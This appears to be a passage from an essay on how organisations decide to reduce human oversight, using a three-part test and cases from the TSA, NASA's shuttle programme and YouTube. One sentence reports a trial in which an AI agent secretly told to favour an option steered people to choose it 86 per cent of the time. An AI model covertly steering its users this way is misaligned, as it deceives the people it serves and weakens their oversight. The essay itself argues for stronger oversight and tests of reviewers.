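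| What did they know beforehand? | The reviewers' catch rate and the system's error rate | A high approval rate and no recent accidents |
| What is the limit? | A maximum rate of missed errors, for a stated type of case and version of the system | Each reduction starts from the previous one |
| How can they go back? | A trigger for restoring the check, and enough trained people to do it | The reviewers have left or lost the skill |

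Someone needs to actually consider a decision to reduce oversight, because people can approve a cut in oversight as carelessly as anything else. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening oversight among the decisions that AI companies could reserve for humans. They also cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They therefore suggest planting flawed proposals among those sent to managers for approval.

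The TSA's quicker airport checks show how a change can pass only part of the test. From 2011 the agency let selected passengers keep their shoes on and their laptops packed. The next year it began doing the same for some passengers whom it assessed only at the airport, using dogs and officers trained to watch behaviour. The agency had made this decision openly, but Grover testified that by December 2014 it had not tested how well the airport assessments worked as a whole. It could still reverse some of the change, and after critical audits it limited these assessments to airports with dog teams and tightened its risk scoring. By its own account, this cut the number of people who got the quicker checks by 20 per cent.

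The limit has to stay fixed when new results come in. The shuttle programme would have done fairly well on the first two questions, because NASA's engineers analysed the O-ring damage beforehand and its managers signed their decisions. But NASA kept increasing the amount of damage it accepted. An organisation may have good reasons to change a limit, but it should then gather new evidence and decide again, rather than relax the limit because nothing went wrong in the last period.

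An organization can also lose the ability to restore a check after relaxing it. YouTube could return videos to human reviewers in 2020 because it still had reviewers. A company that dismisses most of its reviewers would need months to hire and train replacements, and a hospital whose doctors have lost practice might not be able to restore the old standard quickly. Keeping some people in regular practice is part of the cost of relaxing a check safely, and managers should subtract it from the savings they expect.

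A habit that fails the test may still be safe. A team may have drifted into twenty-second reviews and still catch nearly every serious error. Its managers should restore the longer review where mistakes would be severe and test both versions with planted cases. If the shorter one does well enough, someone can adopt it openly, with a limit. If managers write twenty seconds into the manual just because everyone already does it, they entrench the habit without learning whether it is safe.
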